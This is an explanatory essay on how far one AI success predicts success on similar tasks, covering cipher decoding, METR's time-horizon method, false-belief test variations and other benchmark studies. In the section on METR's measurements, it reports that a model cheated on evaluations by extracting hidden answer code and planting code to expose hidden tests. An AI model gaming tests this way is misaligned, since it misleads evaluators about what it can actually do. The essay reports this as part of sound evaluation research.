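Two tasks can be similar in one of these respects and differ widely in another. Searching a ten-million-word archive for one sentence takes a person days, although no step is hard.

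### One decoding rule, 25 settings

In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu", and the reader decodes it by moving each letter back one place. Anyone who can decode a shift of 3 can decode a shift of 2, because the rule is the same and requires slightly less counting.

GPT-4's results didn't follow this pattern. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked it to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each of the 25 possible shifts. Each prompt named the shift and gave an example sentence encoded with it. GPT-4 decoded 82% correctly at a shift of 1 and 76% at a shift of 3, but only 2% at a shift of 2. It also got at least half right at a shift of 13. At all the remaining shifts, it scored below 3%.

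The researchers had predicted this from how often each shift appears in a large sample of web text. The most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. Tutorials tend to start with a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. A shift of 13 was over 100 times more common than a shift of 12. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), a later study, uses shift ciphers because they separate how many steps a task takes from how common it is, which usually go together.

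McCoy and colleagues also found that GPT-4's accuracy depended on how probable the answer was. It decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable. Its mistakes could be fluent. At a shift of 8, a sentence that should have read "But this time, there may also be another reason" came out as "Say what you, think and then be silent." The correct method works letter by letter, so it makes no difference whether the result is a likely sentence. But a language model learns by predicting likely text, and the researchers argue that this training still influences its answers on other tasks.

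These results are now dated. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early *reasoning model*, meaning its developers trained it to work through a problem in steps before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1 decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answers were ordinary sentences, but the gap between the two shifts returned when the answers were less probable. Its accuracy on the cipher task ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

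The gap between common and rare shifts has since narrowed further. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested several models on seven-letter words at all 25 shifts. With a simple prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, averaged 98.4% at its highest effort setting. GPT-4o averaged 79.5% and the largest Llama 3.1 model 44.2%. Since 22 of the 25 shifts are rare, o3-mini must have decoded nearly all the words at rare shifts correctly. But the test used only highly probable words, so it doesn't show whether improbable answers are still harder.

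For GPT-4, closeness to training data predicted success far better than the number of steps did, but it was a much weaker predictor for later models on the same task. It is also the hardest of the five to measure. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers count examples in public collections of web text instead. These counts can mislead. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in them, yet GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents from the public collections.

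Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, argue that a model's initial training text limits the tasks it can solve, even after further training to follow instructions. They compared models before and after this further training and found that both versions tended to do well on the same tasks. Their experiments used small models such as Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Developers now also train models on large numbers of exercises that software can grade, so a task can also be close to the training data because it resembles these exercises. A programming task with automatic tests resembles them more than one where a client has to judge the result, even if both take a person the same time.

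### Counting steps and classifying tasks formally

A simple argument supports measuring complexity in steps. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *q* independently of the others, and a single error ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability *q*^*n*. At 99% per step, it completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 69-step task half the time and a 200-step task 13% of the time. If all steps were equally reliable, a success on one 69-step task would be a reasonable guide to another.

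But steps aren't equally reliable, as the cipher results show. One error doesn't always ruin the result either, since a model that tests its work can often find and fix a mistake. The number of steps in a task is also easy to misjudge. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied whether models find it harder to answer questions about longer videos. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by less than one percentage point each time the relevant footage doubled in length, and the data were consistent with no fall. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more steps, because the questions stay about the same length.

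Comparing tasks by their formal complexity looks more rigorous. Computer scientists classify tasks by the simplest abstract machine that can do them. A *finite-state automaton* reads its input once, in order, and has a fixed number of states, so its memory does not grow with the input. A *pushdown automaton* also has a stack, a memory from which it can remove only the most recently added item. A finite-state automaton can check whether a string of letters contains "abcabb", but checking whether the second half of a string is the first half reversed requires a pushdown automaton.

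de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, compared tasks within these classes. He gave four models up to 100 solved examples in the prompt and then asked about new cases. The best average accuracy was 94% for finding the pattern "abcabb" and 63% for checking whether a series of moves led out of a maze, although he classes both as finite-state tasks. Of the two pushdown tasks, models averaged 73% on tracking the contents of a stack and 61% on recognising reversed strings. The stack task belongs to the more demanding class, yet models did better on it than on the maze.

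A formal class describes how a task's memory needs grow as its inputs get longer, not how hard a particular maze is, so we should expect some unevenness within a class. All four models were also older, such as GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B, and de Wynter excluded reasoning models. He conjectures that reasoning models would do better but still be inconsistent across related tasks.

### METR's time horizon

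Human working time is the most widely used measure of complexity for AI systems, mainly because of METR's work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The method has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable time, an expert estimates one.
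2. A model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a *logistic curve*, that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

The current set has about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the model's 50% horizon and β a number that sets how steeply success falls with length, METR's formula can be written as

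*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is 50%, whatever the value of β. The slope matters everywhere else. METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon, the length at which the curve predicts four successes in five, was only a little over one hour. A β of 0.6 roughly fits both figures and gives these predictions:

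| Human working time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 6 hours | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The model's success rate rises only slowly as tasks get shorter. On these figures, a model with a 12-hour horizon still fails four in ten six-hour tasks. METR warns that a horizon doesn't mean every shorter task can be delegated, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR can't yet measure a 99% horizon, which it estimates would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

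The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model spends working on them. Models usually finish the tasks they complete much faster than people do. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less.

### What the horizon leaves open about a single task

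A model with a 50% horizon of two hours might succeed in half its attempts at every two-hour task, or it might always succeed on half of such tasks and never on the rest. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, fell between these two cases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

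From these proportions, we can calculate how much one success raises the chance of another. Suppose, as a simplification, that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each of the mixed tasks. Its chance on a task picked at random is then 50%. If it succeeds, there is a two-thirds chance that the task is one it always completes and a one-third chance that it is a mixed one, so its chance of succeeding again on the same task is about 83% (⅔ × 100% + ⅓ × 50%). Its chance on a different task, picked independently from the same range, is still 50%.

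That last figure stays the same because the calculation starts from a known record. For a new model, one success would also suggest that the model was capable in general and would raise the forecast for other tasks, as with the student in the earlier example. Once we know a model's average on tasks of a given length, we learn a lot from another success about that particular task, but little about others of the same length.

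### The same length in another kind of work

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When it applied its method to other benchmarks in 2025, the horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming were 50 to 200 minutes or more. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. An earlier study of one of the screen-based benchmarks traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. People click with little effort, so clicking adds almost nothing to a measure based on human time. Models have improved a great deal since, and these ratios are probably out of date, but METR still expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

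Even within software, some measures that seem to track working time don't predict a model's success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark made from real freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no significant correlation with o1's success, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. METR could not explain why.

This unevenness gets its common name from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The "frontier" is the boundary between what a model can and can't do. On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it completed 12% more tasks than those who did not, and their work was better. On another task, which the researchers designed to lie just outside those abilities, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct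 answer.

GPT-4 is long out of date, so that study is a poor guide to which tasks suit a current model. But METR still describes AI capabilities as jagged relative to people's. It has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. Two projects of equal length can differ in how messy they are and in how the work is judged.

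### Three answers for one model

By 2026 the best models were completing most of METR's tasks, which made their horizons hard to measure. In January, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That month METR (2026) published a list of the method's limitations by one of its main authors, who wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Since May, METR has labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

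The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. METR has published some of its tasks and kept the others private. When it left out the public ones, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, which is evidence against contamination. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine learning problems that involve making something as fast or as accurate as possible, and Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at such work in general. So a model may have a much longer horizon for optimisation than for other software tasks, and the lower figure is more relevant to someone whose work involves no optimisation.

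A few results can also change the curve in unexpected ways. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as though the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Without the failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper, so it starts higher and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

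Another difficulty is cheating. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness (METR, 2026). METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it revealed details of the hidden tests by planting code in its early submissions.

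| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement, though its standard practice is to count cheating as failure. That may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes is the worst option for predicting performance on other work, because a real project has no hidden answer to extract. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the 11.3-hour figure depends partly on how METR phrased its instructions.

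### Tasks that people find equally hard

How hard a task is for humans did not predict ChatGPT 3.5's results in school mathematics, although people instinctively use it to compare tasks. Other studies have found a weak or moderate relationship between human difficulty and model performance, and the results depend heavily on the kind of task.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested three families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and compared the results with how hard people expected each item to be. Models made more errors on the items people considered harder, but even the most capable versions made some errors on the easy ones, so users had to check answers at every level of difficulty. Those models are several generations old. Errors on easy tasks have since become rarer,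 but METR's data for 2026 show that even Claude Opus 4.6 failed some tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes.

*HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 combinations of task and language. Developers normally use these tasks to test how well software represents the meaning of texts. The paper ranked the combinations by how well people did, and again by how well models did. The correlation between the human and model rankings averaged 0.52 for nine models and was 0.47 for GPT-5, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship. With only 19 combinations, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that the kinds of task people do badly on are partly the same as those models do badly on.

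In marking school answers, difficulty for people did not reliably predict difficulty for language models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combines the results of many studies of automatic marking, found no reliable relationship between how much human markers disagree about short answers and how accurately models mark them. People disagree because an answer is ambiguous or the marking guide is vague. The paper argues that models have trouble with things that barely slow a teacher down, such as children's spelling.

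Asking a model which tasks are equally hard isn't a reliable way to identify them either. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) had models estimate the difficulty of questions from medical, English and university entrance exams. The estimates matched students' actual results poorly, and the models agreed with one another more than with the students. Larger models weren't reliably better. These were estimates of difficulty for people, so they don't show whether models could predict their own failures.

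### The case for difficulty as a predictor

Most of these examples compare one task with another, which can make performance look more uneven than it is. Averaged over many tasks, difficulty often predicts success well. METR found a consistent relationship between how long a task takes humans and how often models succeed at it, on its own software tasks, a competitive programming benchmark and competition mathematics. This held for both weaker and stronger models. When METR estimated software horizons using only each model's overall score and an assumed slope, the results were usually within 25% of those from the full method, and always within a factor of two.

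The trend over time has been stable as well. On METR's first set of tasks, the best models' horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) enlarged the set, combined the new results with the old figures for early models, and got the same doubling time, 196 days. The trend runs from seconds to hours, so a twofold error in one model's horizon makes little difference to it.

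This wide range also helps explain why the relationship looks so strong. Nearly any measure of difficulty will separate a two-second task from a two-day one, but separating a 90-minute task from a three-hour one is much harder. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time stopped predicting success once models could answer most of the questions. The critical essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' horizons in 2025 lay between one and four hours, and that METR's original set had only 14 tasks of that length. If a model succeeds on half of 14 tasks, its success rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points from chance alone.

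An average may be enough for planning. A company with 100 two-hour programming tasks much like METR's could have expected GPT-5 to complete about half of them, but it could not have known which half. Someone with only one task needs to compare it with tasks that are similar in a way that leaves less variation between them.

### Name the similarity and the spread

Anyone making a claim about "similar" tasks should therefore say in what respect the tasks are similar and give evidence that this system's success rate varies little among tasks that match in that respect. People usually leave out the evidence.

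Suppose someone claims that o3-mini can decode a shift of 17 because it has decoded a shift of 3. The two tasks share a rule, and both involve short, common words. Chen and colleagues tested 25 words at each of 25 shifts, and o3-mini decoded 98.4% of the 625 correctly, making ten errors. Even if all ten occurred at one shift, it would still have decoded 15 of the 25 words there, or 60%, and every word at the other shifts. The spread is small, so the claim is well supported. The same claim about GPT-4 would have been wrong nearly every time.

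The claim that GPT-5 can write one two-hour program because it has written another relies only on the two tasks taking people equally long. Among tasks matched this way, GPT-5's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, so the claim needs a closer match. For example, both programs might use the same language, be about equally well specified and come with automatic tests. Someone would then have to show that GPT-5's results varied less within that narrower group. Researchers can also match tasks by the abilities they require, or use modified versions of the original task.

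Narrowing the group leaves fewer past results that fit it. With only three comparable tasks, nobody can tell whether results vary little across such tasks or those three happened to go well. Without evidence of how much results vary, it is safer to start from the model's average over the broader class, adjust it modestly for the new success, and check the first few results by hand.

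## Change the task and see whether the success survives

A variation test shows how much a success depends on the details of the task. The tester takes a task the model has solved, keeps the part that requires the ability being tested, changes a detail that shouldn't matter, and compares the results. For example, a model that can add should get the same sum right whether the question is about apples or euros. If it solves one version and fails the other, the changed detail is probably the cause, because the rest of the task is the same.

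Some tests instead change a fact that changes the right answer. These catch a model that gives the same answer regardless. For example, take a word problem about adding 23 apples and 34 apples. A model told to always output 57 would pass every test that only replaced the apples with another fruit, but would fail if the 34 were changed to 35.

### A ladder of changes

Psychologists use *false-belief tests* to study *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. In one test, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label. What does she believe is in the bag? The right answer is chocolate, because Sam doesn't know that the bag contains popcorn.

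Suppose a model gets this right. The changes below are ordered from smallest to largest, and each supports a wider claim if the model still succeeds.

| Change | Example | What survival supports |
|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | Sam becomes Priya and the popcorn becomes rice | The model isn't reciting this exact item |
| Wording | Two friends tell the story in a conversation | The success doesn't depend on textbook phrasing |
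| Irrelevant details | The bag is blue and it is raining | The model can ignore what doesn't matter |
| A relevant fact | Sam looks inside before she reads the label | The answer depends on what Sam knows |
| A new rule | Shops in Sam's town always swap these two labels, and she knows it | The model can reason under an unfamiliar convention |
| A new domain | A colleague misses the meeting that moved a deadline, and the model has to say which date she is working towards | The ability extends to another kind of task |

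In the fourth and fifth rows, Sam should believe that the bag holds popcorn.

How much to change the task depends on the claim. If someone wants a model to write to colleagues who missed a meeting, its success with renamed popcorn bags is weak evidence that it can. Each level of change also needs several test items, since a single altered item adds only one more success or failure.

A success that survives changes to a task's content may not survive changes to its formatting. While altering this story for GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, found that an accidental extra space changed the model's most probable answer. The answer was popcorn, at 58%, with one space before "Sam finds the bag", and chocolate, at 53%, with two.

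### The dispute over false beliefs

Ullman was responding to *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, in which the psychologist Michal Kosinski (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 solved 90% of 40 false-belief tasks, about the level of seven-year-old children, and that GPT-4 solved 95%. Half the tasks were like the popcorn story. In the others, someone moves an object without another character knowing. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school, and while John is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. The correct answer is that John will look for the cat in the basket.

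Kosinski had his tasks written specially, so the models were unlikely to have seen these exact stories, but they had probably seen many others with the same plot. Ullman altered the popcorn and cat stories in four ways each so that the usual answer was no longer right, and GPT-3.5 still gave that answer.

| Alteration | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability of that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
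| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
| The cat sits on the basket, then on the box, and John looks around the room | John thinks it is on the basket | 97% |
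| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat to the box | John thinks it is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than an average score. Suppose a machine answers 100 easy multiplications such as 3 × 7 correctly, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but it evidently hasn't learnt a general method for multiplying, which would work on the larger numbers too.

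Kosinski replied in a revised version of his study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023). He pointed out that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few hand-picked failures don't show how often a model fails. Also, a model that fails when the bag is transparent may misunderstand transparency rather than minds.

In the revision, Kosinski also adopted the critics' method. He gave every task three *true-belief controls*, versions of the story in which the character has no reason to be mistaken. In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. He then swapped popcorn and chocolate in the original story and its controls, making eight scenarios. Each scenario had one question about the facts and one about the character's belief, and a model had to answer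 all 16 correctly to be credited with the task.

The controls prevent a program from passing by always repeating the label. Such a program answers the belief question correctly in the original story, in its swapped version, and when the label is correct. But it fails when Sam has looked inside and when her cousin has told her the truth. Even if it answers all the factual questions correctly, it gets only 12 of the 16 questions right and receives no credit for the task.

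On the revised tests, the two models came apart:

| | Original tasks | After revising the stories | With true-belief controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 95% | not given separately here | 75% |

So Ullman was largely right about the model he tested. GPT-3.5's weakness extended beyond two stories, since adding the controls lowered its score across all 40 tasks by 40 percentage points. GPT-4 did much better with the controls added. In the control where a cousin tells Sam about the popcorn, which is almost the same as Ullman's story about the friend, GPT-4 gave the right answer 99.6% of the time. It solved 90% of the container tasks but only 60% of the tasks in which something moves.

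These percentages are lower than the share of questions answered correctly, because a task counts as solved only if all 16 answers are right. A model that answered each question correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, would solve 72% of the tasks (0.98¹⁶). At 90% per question, it would solve 19%. Kosinski notes that his scoring was stricter than is usual in studies of people, so his statement that GPT-4 matched six-year-olds compares results from different tests.

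### What later models add

Ullman expected later models to pass his altered tests, and said that publishing them would probably make things harder for future researchers, because developers' training data could now include them. A model released in 2026 may have been trained on the story of the transparent popcorn bag, the arguments about it and the right answer. Passing would therefore be only weak evidence of a more general ability, and new stories with the same structure would be a better test.

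The cause of the original errors is also still in question. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work in which spelling out what the altered details imply about the scene removed many of the models' errors on Ullman's items. That fits Kosinski's point about transparency. But real stories don't usually spell such things out, so the result is less reassuring for anyone relying on a model to understand one.

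Results get worse as the task changes more, at least for the models tested. *ToMBench* (2024) covers a wider range of social reasoning, such as recognising a social blunder or an attempt to persuade. One version of GPT-4 beat people on the false-belief items, but over the whole range people scored 86.1% and a GPT-4 version that reasoned step by step scored 75.3%. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), GPT-4o-mini had to choose suitable actions in a simulated setting instead of answering questions about a story. Its accuracy was consistently low, and it did no better at working out what one person believes than at working out what one person believes about another's belief. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

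Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe the evidence on whether these models have theory of mind as mixed, and find that more evaluations have not brought agreement. Someone with a practical decision to make can ask the narrower question of whether the model passes new stories of the kind that will come up in its work.

### Making the comparison fair

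An altered task must be no harder than the original, except in the way the tester wants to study. Some of Ullman's items may not meet this requirement. If Sam can't read and can't see into the bag, she has no reason to believe it holds either chocolate or popcorn, so neither food is a correct answer. In the last cat story, John and Mark "don't know what happened in the room" while they were away, so a reader might wonder whether somebody moved the cat again.

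Giving the altered items to people would help show whether the changes made them harder or less clear. Suppose, with invented figures, that people score 95% on the originals and 85% on the altered versions, while a model's score falls from 95% to 60%. Of the model's 35-point drop, 10 points may reflect items that became harder or less clear for everyone. Only the other 25 suggest a weakness particular to the model. The people who take the altered versions should not have seen the originals, because practice would raise their scores.

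The third condition concerns how the tester chooses the alterations. Suppose a model handles 95% of all fair alterations. A critic who tries 50 of them has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one that breaks it. If the critic publishes only the failures, readers can't tell this model from one that fails most of the time. Ullman acknowledges that he did not describe every case he tried. The same selection effect makes a model look better than it is when someone announces one solved problem without the unsolved ones, or when a company demonstrates only the alterations its model handled.

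The remedy is to set a rule in advance for how tasks will be altered, apply it to every task, and report all the results. Kosinski's controls did this by making the same types of change to all 40 tasks. Ullman didn't supply a generator of new items because developers could train a model on its output until the model passed without learning the underlying ability. Testers can reduce that risk by publishing the rule and keeping the items private.

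Ullman's search was still useful, because in all eight failures he found, GPT-3.5 gave the answer that would have been right in the standard story. This suggested a specific weakness, which Kosinski's controls then confirmed on tasks that nobody had selected for failure.

### New numbers and useless details in school mathematics

The best-known variation test in mathematics uses GSM8K, a benchmark of word problems for schoolchildren. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. Most of the 25 models tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Scores fell by several percentage points for some of the weaker models and by less than one point for GPT-4o.

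A further test added a statement that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice as many as on Friday. The added statement is that five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is still 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Scores fell by as much as 65 points, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 17.5.

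Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, criticised the statistics behind the first result. A score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of three percentage points, so a fall of two points may be chance. The new numbers also tended to be larger than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. A fairer test would draw both from the same range.

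These criticisms don't account for falls of 17 or 65 points, but a different one might explain part of these falls. School problems rarely contain irrelevant details, so a pupil could reasonably suspect that the small kiwis matter, and some would subtract them too. Testing people on the same items would show how much of the drop is specific to models.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones. GPT-4o's score barely dropped when only names and numbers changed, so its successors are unlikely to have much trouble with such changes. It is less clear whether they can ignore useless details, since o1-preview's score fell when those were added. Such details are also far more common in real work than in school exercises.

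### Familiar tasks under new rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) made a larger change to 11 kinds of task by altering a convention that people normally leave unstated. In one task, the model had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 35 + 46 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, because 5 + 6 is eleven, which is one nine and two left over. Both bases use the same method of adding columns and carrying.

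The researchers also included simple questions to check that a model had understood the new convention. Without these, a model that had misread the instructions would look like one that couldn't apply them. GPT-4 and the other models usually did better than guessing under the new rules, but substantially worse than under the familiar ones. One would expect this if the models had learnt something general about each task but also relied heavily on its common form.

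For these models, a high score under the usual convention was a poor predictor of the score under another. This doesn't show that models reason differently from people, who would also do worse in base 9, at least at first, because they have had years of practice in base 10. The drop may have shrunk since 2024. On shift ciphers, the gap between common and rare shifts nearly closed for reasoning models when the messages were made of ordinary words. Only a new test on current models could show whether the same has happened for all 11 of these tasks.

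### Languages that nobody speaks

A tester can also avoid familiar tasks by inventing the rules. Two studies did this with languages and reached conclusions that seem incompatible.

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) used languages drawn at random. Each language was the set of strings of the letters a, b and c that a particular three-state finite automaton accepts. One contains every string whose letters add up to a multiple of three, if a counts as 0, b as 1 and c as 2. In the main task, the model saw a string of 30 letters. Each of the first 29 was followed by a 1 if the string so far belonged to the language and a 0 if it didn't, and the model had to supply the digit after the 30th.

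The researchers compared the models with simple programs called *n-grams*. A 4-gram finds other places where the last three characters occur and predicts whatever usually came next, without representing the rule.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always giving the more common digit | 68.9% |
| o3-mini, without being told the structure | 74.7% |
| GPT-5, without being told the structure | 83.6% |
| Best language model, a small Qwen 2.5 | 88.7% |
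| 4-gram | 91.1% |
| Trying every possible three-state automaton | 96.4% |
| GPT-5, told that a three-state automaton made the string | 96.7% |

Without an explanation of the structure, no language model beat the 4-gram, either in this task or in a second one that tested string completion. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models have learnt particular languages and not "a general theory of language". That conclusion looks too broad, because the last row of the table shows that GPT-5 did as well as an exhaustive search once it knew what kind of rule to look for. It could solve the problem, but had trouble recognising an unfamiliar kind of problem from unexplained examples. An explanation helped less in the string-completion task, where the most helpful description raised GPT-5's score from 77.9% to 87.5%, still short of the 4-gram's 89.6%. GPT-5's figures are uncertain by several points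 because the researchers tested it on only 30 languages, owing to the cost.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described the rules of invented languages in plain English and gave no examples. The "stochastic parrot" view is that language models only recombine surface patterns in text. The researchers chose rules that work against such patterns, so a model that followed only familiar word sequences would get them wrong.

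In one test, GPT-4o received a list of letter pairs that are rare in English and had to write either an ordinary English story or a story in a language built from those pairs. The listed pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the typical English story and 57% in the invented language. The list was the same both times, so GPT-4o was not just repeating its prompt.

A harder test involved translating between two invented systems. In one system the ending -qw marks the past, -jx the present and -kz the future. In the other, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future, so copying the endings changes the meaning. About 15 such constraints applied at once. All five set-ups (GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and a Qwen model with and without step-by-step thinking) came closer to the right answers than random strings did. The hardest version replaced words with digits and punctuation, and the scores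 of nearly all the set-ups dropped sharply. On a 0-to-1 scale of similarity to the correct answer, Qwen with thinking had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06, and OLMo and Llama 0.

Zimmerman and colleagues offer this as an existence proof, and it is a good one. Qwen sometimes produced a translation that matched the answer key exactly, which is very hard to explain by familiar word sequences. Gupta and colleagues asked how often models succeed and whether they beat a simple alternative. A model can succeed sometimes without succeeding often or beating that alternative. The tasks also differed, since one study required models to follow a stated rule and the other required them to discover one. Together, the results suggest that success depends heavily on whether the user can explain an unfamiliar task. In both studies, success fell as the required output looked less like anything common. Neither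 study shows how a 2026 frontier model would do.

### Potemkin understanding

Examiners ask only a few questions on each topic, and this usually works because people misunderstand things in known ways. Pupils who are confused about decimals often think that the number with more digits is larger, or that the one with fewer is. Two questions are enough to catch both groups, because the first will say that 0.125 is larger than 0.5 and the second will say that 0.2 is larger than 0.34. A pupil who gets both right probably has neither misconception.

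Mancoridis, Weeks, Vafa and Mullainathan (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this reasoning fails for models. They call a small set of questions a *keystone* if no person who misunderstands the concept could answer all of them correctly. A keystone is a valid test of a model's understanding only if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's. If they aren't, the model may answer every question correctly and still fail in ways that no person would. The paper calls this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend. In its opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, fills in a missing line with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly recognises that the word doesn't rhyme.

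The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concept correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked at how the models used the concepts they had defined correctly, and calculated a "potemkin rate" for each kind of use. The rate was 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. The classification rate is scaled so that guessing scores 1, so 0.55 means the models got about 28% of yes-or-no questions wrong.

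The comparison with people is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that people who can define a concept correctly can also use it, but plenty of people can say what a sonnet is and couldn't write one. To show that this gap is specific to models, someone would have to give people the same definitions and exercises. The seven models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old, and failure rates may be much lower for newer ones. But whatever the rates, an exam designed around human mistakes isn't guaranteed to detect other kinds.

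Even a high correlation between models' scores on two kinds of task doesn't show that a model which passes one kind will pass the other. Kosinski tested 11 models, ranging from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and found a correlation of 0.98 between their scores on the container tasks and on the moving-object tasks. He takes this as a sign that one ability lies behind both. But almost any two tests would rank models that far apart in much the same order, and GPT-4 itself scored 90% on the container tasks and only 60% on the moving-object tasks.

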